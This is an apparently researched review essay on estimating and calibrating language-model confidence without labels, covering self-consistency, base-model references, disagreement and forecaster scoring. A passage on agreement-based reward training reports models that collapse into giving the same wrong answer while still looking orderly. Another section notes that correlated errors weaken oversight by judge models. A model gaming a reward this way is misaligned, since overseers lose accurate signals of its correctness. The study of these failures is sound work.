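BASC reduced the calibration error of token probabilities by more than half without labels. Stated confidence did worst, even with the best of ten prompts. BASC also works when the model's internals are inaccessible. A version that got its features from a different, freely available model had an ECE of 0.083 and an AUROC of 0.705.

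BASC on token probabilities has the lowest ECE of the label-free methods, but it is not the most useful. It leaves the answers in essentially the same order, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better, and its AUROC of 0.647 is slightly below that of the raw probabilities. The learned score separates them better. Using a hundred extra answers works better still, and even beats the version trained with labels, presumably because the extra answers provide new evidence about the question itself.

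The results for 100 answers also indicate the size of the inequality's second term, the gap between self-consistency and correctness. With that many answers, the estimate of self-consistency is nearly exact, so most of the remaining calibration error must come from this gap. The error is only 0.037 for maths but 0.144 for science and trivia. Grading may explain part of the difference, because a science or trivia answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Labels help most on science and trivia, where they reduce the ECE to 0.064.

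Using pairs also requires fewer answers. *Unsupervised Confidence Calibration for Reasoning LLMs from a Single Generation* describes a related method that derives a target from self-consistency and then trains a predictor to reproduce it. When Zollo and colleagues compared BASC with two predictors of this general kind, BASC had a lower calibration error with 800 answers in total than the predictors did with 8,000.

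The proof requires the calibration questions to come from the same source as the later ones. To see what happens when they don't, the researchers calibrated on some languages, sets of maths problems or sets of general questions and tested on others of the same kind. Across these tests, BASC with a learned score had an average ECE of 0.110, compared with 0.175 for token probabilities and 0.236 for stated confidence. BASC on token probabilities was less robust. When it was calibrated on one set of maths problems and tested on another, its ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 of the unadjusted probabilities. The relation between token probability and agreement seems to differ from one set to the next.

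### Why agreement should work at all

Nothing in the definition of self-consistency mentions the truth, so it needs explaining why the two are so close on maths problems. Researchers first used agreement as a warning sign. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

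where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers all mean the same, H is 0. If eight mean one thing and two another, it is 0.50. A high value suggests that the model is guessing, but H isn't a probability of being correct.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use the same grouping to get a probability. They treat the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence in the most common answer, and call the model semantically calibrated if this share matches how often that answer is right. They then explain why a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token of ordinary text, should have this property.

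Nakkiran and colleagues start from the training objective, which is the log loss of the model's predictions. Suppose that on questions where 70% of a model's answers mean the same thing, that common answer is right only 60% of the time. If the model made every wording of the common answer a little less likely, so that together they had a probability of 60%, its loss would fall by about 0.023 per question. They prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They then assume that training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

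The adjustment isn't always easy, because the model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely in all its wordings, it must roughly estimate, before the first token, how likely it is to end up at Paris. A model should therefore be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, a prediction one can test on a given model without labels.

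More than 650 experiments, with models from four families and 50 answers to each question, mostly fit the theory. Nearly all the base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were well calibrated, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. More accurate base models were not better calibrated.

The theory doesn't guarantee calibration for models trained further with a different objective, or for models that reason before they answer and so can't predict their answer in advance. Both kinds were often miscalibrated. In one comparison of three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model, the base version and one trained further on example answers were better calibrated than one trained on preferences between answers. Some methods therefore use a base model's confidence for the version trained further from it. Base models that reasoned through school maths problems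 were *under*confident, because their most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a modest share of the votes.

The nine models in the BASC experiment have both features that remove the theoretical reason to expect calibration, yet their agreement tracked correctness well on maths. The theory does not explain this empirical result, so there is less reason to expect it to hold in a new domain.

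The theory also implies that labels play a part during training, when the loss compares the model's predictions with the answers in the text. If most of that text repeats a misconception, the same mechanism should calibrate the model to the text, and the model would agree with itself on the misconception.

### When every attempt makes the same mistake

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question in 90% of its attempts. The answer's self-consistency is 0.9, so a method that estimates self-consistency perfectly gives this wrong answer a confidence of 0.9. Further attempts don't expose the error because most of them share it.

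In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the most extreme form of this, which they called self-consistent errors, where the model's main answer was wrong and 15 further attempts all meant the same thing. Among models from 2024 with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Checking for agreement could therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

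Semantic entropy separated correct answers from inconsistent errors well, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. For self-consistent errors, its AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54, no better than chance. This is nearly true by definition, since answers that never vary have almost no entropy. Signals that don't depend on repetition remained somewhat useful. On these errors, the probability a model assigned to its own answer being true had AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75, and supervised classifiers trained on the model's internal states reached 0.75 to 0.86 on familiar types of questions. A different model may also help, since a second model consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where the first made self-consistent errors.

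On about 22% of the maths problems in Li and Long's test of gpt-4.1-mini, none of the model's nine attempts gave the right answer, so no way of counting the votes could have found it. They define a problem's vote margin as the probability of the right answer minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. Without labels, the votes show how far ahead the leading answer is, but not whether the margin is positive or negative.

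Taking a majority vote over more attempts raises accuracy on some problems and lowers it on others. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a single attempt is right with probability 0.40, a vote among three attempts with probability 0.35, and a vote among 101 with probability 0.02. As attempts are added, the share that agree on the wrong answer settles at 60%.

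Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the resulting limit the modal ceiling. As the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right, and it can't rise further. They compare this with coverage, the share of problems on which at least one attempt is right, using published records from older models:

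| Model and problems | Attempts per problem | At least one attempt right | Vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, school maths | 10,000 | 100% | 87% |
| Llama-3-70B, school maths | 10,000 | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, competition maths | 256 | 88% | 45% |

In the last row, the vote had nearly reached its ceiling after about 64 attempts. The gap between the last two columns consists of problems that the model can solve but whose right answer it can't pick out. A reliable checker, such as a test suite for a program, would close it. (Bay and Yearick also derive a separate limit, on how much repeated attempts reveal about a model's average accuracy.)

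The small model's record also shows the opposite mistake, underconfidence. The model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems, but its vote was right on 45%. So on more than half of the problems that the vote got right, the right answer had no majority and won only because the wrong answers were scattered. On those problems, the winner's share of the votes was too low as a measure of confidence. Self-consistency overstates confidence when wrong answers coincide and understates it when they scatter, and these two errors in confidence can partly cancel in an average over many questions.

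### Training a model to agree with itself

Agreement can also serve as a reward in training, because it needs no labels. The model answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* with a 7-billion-parameter maths model and 32 answers per problem. On two of three training sets, the model's accuracy on separate test problems peaked at about the same level as when it was trained with true labels. On the third set, which had 17,398 harder problems, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

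After the collapse, the model wrote near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Its reward was close to the maximum because its answers almost always agreed with each other. Its confidence, measured by that agreement, was close to 100%, but its accuracy had fallen sharply.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after a collapse of this type, the model's reasoning stayed largely orderly, but the model put an incorrect but consistent answer in the final box. A reader who judged such a model by its written reasoning could easily miss the collapse.

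He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the reward does to a single question. Let p be the probability of the most common answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous version of the model. A complete update against that version changes p to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

Each complete update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by the same factor, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose the factor is 2, and the most common answer is a wrong one that starts at 40%, while the right one starts at 35%. After five complete updates, the wrong answer has a probability of about 96% and the right one less than 3%. Real training steps make only part of a complete update, but He and colleagues prove that the probability of the most common answer still approaches 1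 if that answer stays the most common throughout. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar result.

In their experiments, accuracy rose and then fell in almost every setting, and the most stable setting they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) likewise found that every model it tested failed under prolonged training on such rewards, except one specialised in maths, which stayed stable with majority voting.

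Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain that accuracy can rise even though each question reinforces only its own most common answer, because the model learns from many questions at once. At typical batch sizes, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The outcome depends on whether the wrong votes on different questions push the model in the same direction.

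In five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from true labels, within measurement error. The researchers also deliberately corrupted the true labels. Flipping 20% of them at random left the average direction of the update unchanged. Flipping 20% by a rule based on answer length reduced the update's cosine similarity to the correct direction from 1 to 0.29, and flipping 31% this way made it point slightly the wrong way. The random flips are again independent noise, while the length-based flips are shared error, here shared between questions instead of between attempts at one question.

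Even so, true labels worked better. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on 500 test problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with true labels. Single-answer accuracy rose almost equally, by 24 percentage points with majority-vote rewards and 26 with true labels. Training on agreement thus mostly taught the model to give, on its first attempt, the answer it would otherwise have found by voting.

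Wilson and colleagues expect more damage when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, because the same wrong votes accumulate. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied such a case by training models on the test problems without labels. On 500 competition problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model became less accurate on 53.8% of the problems and newly learned to solve 0.2%. A stronger model, Qwen3-4B, became less accurate on 0.8% and newly learned to solve 0.4%. The damage to the Llama model was not visible in its overall accuracy, which rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

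The effect on calibration is more worrying for anyone who uses agreement as a measure of confidence. At the start of Wilson and colleagues' runs, the share of answers that matched the majority was 9 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. The gap grew to 15 points with majority-vote rewards and stayed at 9 to 10 with true labels. *From the Inside Out* (2026) also found that the majority's share rose much faster with votes than with labels, without a matching gain in accuracy. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on a set of just 30 test problems, accuracy didn't collapse, but for nearly every problem the model ended up giving the same answer on each attempt. Agreement was then close to 100% whether the answer was right or wrong, so it no longer helped to tell them apart.

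Several training changes delay or reduce the damage without using labels. Shafayat and colleagues kept training stable by taking the votes from a fixed copy of the original model. In another experiment, they trained only on the third of the problems with the strongest initial majorities. Lin, Kuai and colleagues tracked how often the most common answer changed from one step to the next. In the Llama model, the right answer made up 41% of the attempts while the votes were changing often, but only 3% once they had settled. When they reduced or skipped updates on problems at risk and gave some reward to frequent minority answers, that model got worse on 28% of problems, down from 60%. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) replaced the vote with a measure of consensus that can sometimes favour a correct minority answer. Averaged over 42 combinations of model and test, it improved accuracy by 21.7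 percentage points, compared with 20.4 for majority voting.

None of these signals can confirm that the answer a model has settled on is right. The simplest safeguard Shafayat and colleagues tested uses a few labels. They held back 1% of the large training set, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on those problems peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at that point.

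## Can another predictor stand in for the right answers?

An evaluator with no labels can still compare the agent with another source, such as a weaker model whose confidence is more reliable, a separately trained model or a group of forecasters. The other source may not make the errors that the agent repeats on every attempt. But it makes errors too, and the evaluator can't learn anything about calibration from the comparison without assuming something about those errors.

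### Correcting a strong predictor with a calibrated one

A weaker predictor can have more trustworthy confidence than a stronger one. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong and colleagues use the weaker predictor as a reference to correct the stronger one.

In their example, two predictors estimate the probability that an investment will double in value. The strong predictor gives 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the other half. The reference always gives 50%, and we know it is calibrated, so half of the investments must double. The strong predictor can't be calibrated, because its probabilities average only 40%.

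Kong and colleagues call two predictors mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. No pattern does so here, because a bettor could buy bets at the strong predictor's prices, which average 0.40, sell them at the reference's price of 0.50, and make an average profit of 0.10 whatever happened. Similar profits underlie Kato's certificates.

To correct the strong predictor, we look for the nearest probabilities that the reference allows. If a and b are the true success rates in the two halves, the reference requires (a + b)/2 = 0.5. Under the Brier score, "nearest" means the smallest average squared change, and the nearest pair to 10% and 70% is 20% and 80%. Each probability moves by 0.1, so the average squared change is 0.01. The Brier score improves by that amount in every world where the reference is calibrated:

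| True success rates in the two halves | Brier score with 10% and 70% | Brier score with 20% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 100% and 0% | 0.65 | 0.64 |

In the last row, the strong predictor gives the opposite of the right answer every time. The correction still improves its score by 0.01, because the method guarantees an improvement, but the result can be too poor to use, as it is here.

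The general theorem has a geometric proof. Let q be the strong predictor's probability, h the corrected one, and p the true success rate among cases with the same q. The true rates belong to the set that the reference allows, and this set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Moving to the nearest point of a convex set brings one closer to every point in it, by an amount that follows from a version of Pythagoras' theorem:

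$$\text{average of }(q-p)^2 \ \ge\ \text{average of }(h-p)^2 + \text{average of }(q-h)^2.$$

The last term is the guaranteed improvement. For other proper scores, such as log loss, a Bregman divergence replaces the squared distance. Here, that divergence is the expected extra loss from reporting q when the probability is really h. Kong and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement is positive exactly when the two predictors are not mutually calibrated, and that in at least one possible world the actual improvement is no larger than the guaranteed one.

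If the predictors are mutually calibrated, the method changes nothing, even if the strong one is badly overconfident. Suppose the strong predictor gives 20% in some cases and 80% in others, the reference always gives 50%, and the true rates are 40% and 60%. Both of the strong predictor's probabilities are off by 20 percentage points, but their average is right, and a constant reference can only be used to check the average. More errors can be found with a reference that distinguishes between cases. If the reference gives 60% in exactly the cases where the strong predictor gives 90%, the true rate in those cases must be 60%, and the method replaces 90% with 60%.

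A real reference is never perfectly calibrated. For that situation the guarantee becomes

$$\text{improvement} \ \ge\ A - B\sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where A is the improvement that a perfect reference would guarantee, ε measures the reference's calibration error, and B grows with how far the correction moves the probabilities. In the investment example one can work out the exact effect. If a share m of all investments double, the Brier score improves by 0.2(m − 0.4) − 0.01. With m = 0.45, so that the reference is 5 percentage points too high, the correction has no effect on the score. With m = 0.40 it makes the score worse by 0.01, because the strong predictor's average was right all along.

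### Base models as the reference

For a language model, a natural candidate for the reference is its base model, the version that has not yet been trained to follow instructions. This further training usually makes the model more accurate and more overconfident. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked this through the published stages of Olmo2-7B. On trivia questions, the calibration error of the model's token probabilities was 0.16 after the first stage of further training, 0.20 after the second and 0.21 after the last.

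The simplest way to use the base model is to make the trained model's confidence similar to the base model's. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw scores for the answer options by a number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing which option comes first. Developers normally use labels to choose the temperature, but they could instead choose the temperature that brings the trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

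*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that copying the base model's confidence on every question overcorrects, leaving the trained model underconfident. The base model's confidence refers to its own answer, which may differ from the trained model's. Suppose the two models disagree on 20% of questions, and on those the base model is right 30% of the time and the trained model 55%. If the trained model copied the base model's confidence everywhere, its average confidence would equal the base model's accuracy, which is 5 percentage points below the trained model's accuracy.

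Disagreements also distort the choice of temperature. When the models disagree on a question with two options, the base model gives the trained model's choice less than 50%. Raising the temperature can lower the trained model's probability for that choice towards 50% but never below it, so the best temperature for that question is infinite. Luo and colleagues therefore designed their method, DACA, to choose the temperature using only the questions on which both models give the same answer. They state a similar result about infinite temperature for any number of options, but with four it can fail if both models strongly favour the same two options in a different order.

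For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, DACA reduced the ECE from 23.7% to 8.6%, averaged over the 57 subjects of a general exam. Temperature scaling with labels reached 9.8%. The reference can also be the base version of a different model. With the base version of Gemma-3-12B as the reference, DACA reduced the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical exam questions from 21.2% to 7.0%. The method assumes that a temperature that suits the questions on which the models agree also suits the remaining questions, which are probably harder.

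Kong and colleagues compared their projection with DACA on three families of models with about 8 billion parameters. In each family, the base model was the reference for the version trained to follow instructions. The table shows the ECE on two multiple-choice tests, the MMLU-Redux exam and CommonsenseQA, which tests common sense.

| Model and questions | Base model | Trained model | Projection | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
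|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, exam | 0.031 | 0.127 | 0.035 | 0.099 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.1, exam | 0.021 | 0.253 | 0.134 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| Ministral 3, exam | 0.053 | 0.166 | 0.022 | 0.091 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3, common sense | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.027 |
| Llama 3.1, common sense | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.105 | 0.074 | 0.047 |
| Ministral 3, common sense | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.057 | 0.167 | 0.111 |

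The projection reduced the trained model's ECE by 47% to 87% across all six rows, and the model's answers stayed about as accurate. Neither label-free method is clearly better, but DACA did much better on the two Llama rows, where the base model gave unusually many low-confidence answers and so was a less informative reference. The last row is odd because the base model was hardly better calibrated than the trained one, yet the projection was far better calibrated than either. The theorem doesn't guarantee that, and I wouldn't count on it with another model.

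In the fourth row, a user could simply have used the base model instead of correcting the trained one, because the base model was slightly more accurate (83.2% against 82.8%) and as well calibrated as the corrected version. In the other five rows the trained model was about 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate, which is a reason to correct it rather than use the base model. The evaluator also has to know that the base model is better calibrated than the trained model. When nothing is known about a family of models, Kong and colleagues suggest checking this on a small labelled sample, which they don't use to fit the correction.

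### From multiple choice to written answers

The projection needs a list of possible reports, which is impractical for free text. Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by asking the base model about the trained model's answer directly. The simpler of their two methods has three steps:

1. The trained model answers the question.
2. The base model reads the question and that answer, and computes the probability it would have given to each token.
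3. The average of those probabilities is the confidence.

This requires running a second model on every answer. To reduce the compute, they use unlabelled questions to learn a linear map from the trained model's last internal state to the base model's. They then feed the mapped state through the base model's output layer, so only a small part of the base model has to run.

The tests covered three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and five sets of questions. The trained models' own token probabilities had an average ECE of 0.370. Running the base model lowered this to 0.164, and the linear map lowered it to 0.186. Temperature scaling with labels gave an average of 0.087. ECE varied widely between question sets. With the base model, the ECE for Llama 3.1 was 0.03 on trivia questions and 0.30 on SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia articles.

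The linear map has one clear advantage over labels, which is that its calibration changes less when the questions change. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another, the Llama model's ECE was on average almost the same as when they used the same set for both. With temperature scaling, the ECE rose by 0.089. A temperature chosen with labels partly reflects how hard the labelled questions were, whereas the map is trained without the right answers.

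Tan and colleagues left complex reasoning untested, and there the approach seems to fail. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo and colleagues took five Qwen3 reasoning models and had the matching base models score their responses. They measured the root-mean-square version of ECE:

| Questions | Base model scores the final answer only | Base model scores the whole response | Agreement among 100 further answers |
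|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.807 | 0.401 | 0.037 |
| Multilingual maths | 0.675 | 0.362 | 0.064 |
| Science | 0.608 | 0.245 | 0.168 |
| Trivia | 0.479 | 0.245 | 0.123 |
| Web search questions | 0.346 | 0.136 | 0.204 |

The reasoning models solved 91% of the school maths problems, so an error of 0.8 must be mostly underconfidence. A base model that sees a problem and a bare number, without the reasoning in between, will probably give that number a low probability. Including the reasoning improved calibration, but the AUROC of the resulting confidence was between 0.34 and 0.43 for all five models, so wrong responses tended to get higher confidence than right ones. The models may write longer and more repetitive reasoning when they get stuck, and repetitive text is easy to predict.

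Zollo and colleagues conclude that base-model confidence did worse than agreement on every dataset, but base-model confidence had the lower calibration error on the web search questions. Their broader point still seems right to me. The base model is a good reference for short factual answers, which it could have written itself, but a poor one for long reasoning that the model learned to produce only through further training.

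### When disagreement equals error

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, used a second model without assuming it was better than the first. They trained the same type of image classifier twice on the same data, changing only the random choices made during training. The share of new images on which the two networks disagreed was close to the share that each network got wrong. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so an evaluator could use them to estimate accuracy and compare that estimate with the average confidence.

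To see why it might work, imagine training a very large number of such networks, and take all the images that 80% of them call a cat and 20% call a dog. Suppose this ensemble is calibrated, so that 80% of these images really show cats. A randomly chosen network is then right with probability

$$0.8\times0.8 + 0.2\times0.2 = 0.68,$$

because it says "cat" 80% of the time and is then right 80% of the time, and similarly for "dog". Two randomly chosen networks agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, which is the same sum. Both the error rate and the disagreement rate are 0.32. With more classes, both are one minus the sum of the squared vote shares.

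The calculation used calibration to replace the share of cats with the share of votes for "cat". If only 60% of the images show cats, the networks still disagree on 32% of all the images, but their error rate is 1 − (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 44%.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this is close to circular. The method estimates error without labels, but only for a calibrated ensemble, and checking the ensemble's calibration on new data requires labels. They also found that an ensemble's calibration can get worse as disagreement increases. The estimate is then least reliable on unfamiliar data, where people most want it.

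I think the objection rules out using disagreement as proof of accuracy on new data, but disagreement can still be used as a warning sign. Someone who has confirmed the equality with labels on one stream of data can track the disagreement rate on later data from the same stream. A sudden rise would be a reason to buy more labels.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

With language models, the second model usually comes from a different developer, so the two are not random draws from one training procedure. A bit of counting shows what the disagreement rate then measures. Let both models be wrong on a share e of the questions. Let b be the share on which both are wrong, and s the fraction of those on which they give the same wrong answer. Then

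$$\text{disagreement} = 2(e-b) + b(1-s) = 2e - b(1+s).$$

For two models that are each wrong 30% of the time, this gives very different results depending on how much their errors overlap:

| Both wrong | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Disagreement | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% (independent errors, four options) | 33% | 48% | 30% |
| 20% | 60% | 28% | 30% |
| 25% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
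| 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |

When two predictors make independent errors, their rate of disagreement is much too high to be a good estimate of the error rate. The two rates are equal only at one particular degree of overlap between the errors, and an evaluator without labels can't tell how much the errors overlap.

Different models' errors appear to overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. (On a question with four options, wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time.) Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their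 developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favour other models that resemble them.

These results are compatible with *Too Consistent to Detect*, where a second model rarely repeated the first model's self-consistent errors. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, while that finding also includes questions that the second model got right or answered inconsistently. A second model can still catch errors that repetition misses, but turning its agreement into a probability of being correct requires knowing how often the two are wrong together. If the trend with accuracy continues, agreement between two strong models is weaker evidence than agreement between two weak ones.

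### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Forecasters have faced the same problem for longer. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) shows how to score a forecast against an unreliable substitute for the outcome and still get, on average, the score the true outcome would give.

Suppose an event either happens (Y = 1) or doesn't (Y = 0), and the substitute Z is a yes or no from someone else. Z misses a fraction e₁ of the events that happen and wrongly reports a fraction e₀ of those that don't. Let S₁ and S₀ be the scores that a forecast would get if the event did and didn't happen. We want to award scores R₁ when Z is yes and R₀ when Z is no, so that the average comes out right in both cases:

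$$(1-e_1)R_1 + e_1R_0 = S_1, \qquad e_0R_1 + (1-e_0)R_0 = S_0.$$

These are two equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

$$R_1=\frac{(1-e_0)S_1-e_1S_0}{1-e_0-e_1}, \qquad R_0=\frac{(1-e_1)S_0-e_0S_1}{1-e_0-e_1}.$$

A forecast of 0.8 has a Brier score of S₁ = 0.04 if the event happens and S₀ = 0.64 if it doesn't. With e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.1, the formulas give R₁ = −0.131 and R₀ = 0.726. If the event happens, Z is yes 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.8 × (−0.131) + 0.2 × 0.726 = 0.04, which equals S₁. Scoring the forecast directly against Z would give an average of 0.16. Real Brier scores are never negative, so R₁ means nothing for a single forecast, and only averages over many forecasts are informative.

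The correction makes the scores noisier. For a given forecast, the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − e₀ − e₁)². If half of all events happen and Z is wrong 40% of the time whether or not the event happens, the variance is 25 times what it would be with the true outcomes, so the same precision takes 25 times as many questions. If Z is no better than a coin toss, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

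The error rates are also unknown, but Liu and colleagues recover them from how often forecasters agree. For each question they take three forecasters and turn each forecast into a yes or no at random, with the stated probability. If a share p of events happen, and the three make their errors independently, then

$$\begin{aligned}
\Pr(\text{one given report is yes}) &= p(1-e_1)+(1-p)e_0,\\
\Pr(\text{two given reports are yes}) &= p(1-e_1)^2+(1-p)e_0^2,\\
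\Pr(\text{all three are yes}) &= p(1-e_1)^3+(1-p)e_0^3.
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the observed frequencies are 52%, 38.8% and 30.76%. One solution is p = 0.6, e₁ = 0.2 and e₀ = 0.1. The only other solution is its mirror image, in which 40% of events happen and the reports are wrong most of the time. To choose between them, the evaluator has to know whether more than half of the events happen. Comparing four or more reports adds no information.

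The method depends on the forecasters' errors being independent given the truth. If all three forecasters copy the same newspaper, any one of them says "yes" as often as two or all three say it together, and the equations give error rates of zero. The method would then score every forecaster against the newspaper instead of the truth. Liu and colleagues accept that no mechanism can work without labels if forecasters have side information that coordinates their reports. Language models often share errors, so three of them would be a poor choice of forecasters.

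Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 sets of human predictions, from geopolitical forecasts to trivia and art prices. The correlation between forecasters' surrogate scores and their true scores was above 0.8 in nine of the sets, for each of three scoring rules. But the surrogate scores made forecasters look about 20% better than they were. Shared errors would have this effect, though the study doesn't establish the cause. Of the forecasters that the method placed in the top 10%, about 40% were actually in the top 10% by Brier score.

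The data favoured the method in two ways. Questions had at least 18 answers on average, and the correlations fell when there were only four or five. In the seven sets of geopolitical and similar forecasts, the majority was right on 86% to 96% of the questions, so other people's forecasts were a good substitute for the outcome. In the MIT sets, which include the trivia, the majority was right on only 58% to 76%.

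### Questions that never resolve

Some questions will never have an observable outcome, such as how many people would have died in a pandemic under a policy that no government adopted. For these, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes splitting skilled forecasters into two separate teams and paying each forecaster according to how close they come to the other team's median. If the other team is skilled and makes an effort, the best way to predict its median is to work out the right answer.

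That reasoning has a gap, which the paper sets out with three forecasters who win a prize if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all do serious modelling and answer 500 million. They could also all do a quick search and answer 100 million, or all answer zero. In each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone. The honest outcome is the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one forecaster will always do the work, and that anyone else who does it will reach the same number. (The models that collapsed when trained on agreement with themselves had found the equivalent of answering zero.)

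Forecasters also have an incentive to leave out what others don't know. A forecaster who has read a useful article in a rare language does better to ignore it if the other team probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues answer that someone on a large team will probably have seen it. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. But adding people is less effective against a shared bias. If the other team is known to be too optimistic, the payment rewards copying its optimism, and the only protection is to recruit forecasters whose record shows little bias.

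To test the method, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities that would become known within the month, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, with prizes awarded for closeness to the outcome, for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of top forecasters, or by lottery. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations relative to the lottery group's average, so lower is better.

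| Prize for | Error of the central estimate | Error over five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Predicting the panel worked as well as predicting the outcome on the central estimate, and both beat the lottery. On the five percentiles, predicting the panel was slightly worse than predicting the outcome (p = 0.03). The newsletter post *the forecasting proficiency test* similarly reports, from other work, that scoring people on how well they predict the crowd's forecast evaluates them almost as well as scoring them on outcomes.

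But neither column measures calibration. The second is the sum of the squared distances from each percentile to the outcome, which a forecaster would minimise by giving the same best guess for all five percentiles. So the experiment shows that the method makes people try harder to find the right number, but not whether it also makes their stated ranges the right width.

In their other study, Karger and colleagues extended the method to questions without outcomes. They asked two teams of a dozen proven forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 if the government immediately adopted each of 13 policies or packages of policies. The teams converged, and the researchers judge that the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight. The convergence is weak evidence, because the teams were paid for converging. *improving judgments of existential risk* proposes the same method for threats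 to humanity's survival. There, the case for trusting the forecasters rests on their record with questions that resolved within a few years. Both teams could share a blind spot about rarer and more distant events that this record would not reveal.

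## What do repeated and similar scenarios do to calibration measures?

Even an evaluator who has every label can't always tell whether the confidence in a single case was right. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 patients a 70% chance of recovering, and about 700 recover. Every patient may have had a 70% chance, or about 70% of them may have been certain to recover and the rest certain not to. If the second is true, the model was off by 30 percentage points for the first group and 70 for the other, an average of 42. The evaluator can't tell these possibilities apart from the outcomes alone, because each patient has only one.

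Gao, Parameswaran and Peng prove a general version of this in *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2017). Their theorem applies when every input is so rare that a sample of n labelled cases will almost never contain the same input twice. No test on such a sample can both accept the probabilities more than two thirds of the time when they are exactly right and accept them less than a third of the time when they are far off. For a model that always says 70%, "far off" means an average error above 15 percentage points.

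Repeated trials make it possible to tell the two worlds apart. If the same patients could go through the same illness again, each patient's two outcomes would always match in the second world but would match only 58% of the time in the first. We can't run that test on patients, but a language model can attempt the same question a hundred times, and an evaluator with the answer key can count the successes.

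When no case repeats, the evaluator can still check calibration, because calibration concerns averages over cases with similar confidence. Gao and colleagues measure it by the largest error in any interval of confidence, which equals the cutoff calibration error, and prove that a labelled sample estimates this error reliably. In their simulation, a standard classifier judged whether computer-generated documents belonged to a topic, and it was almost perfectly calibrated even though its individual probabilities were badly wrong.

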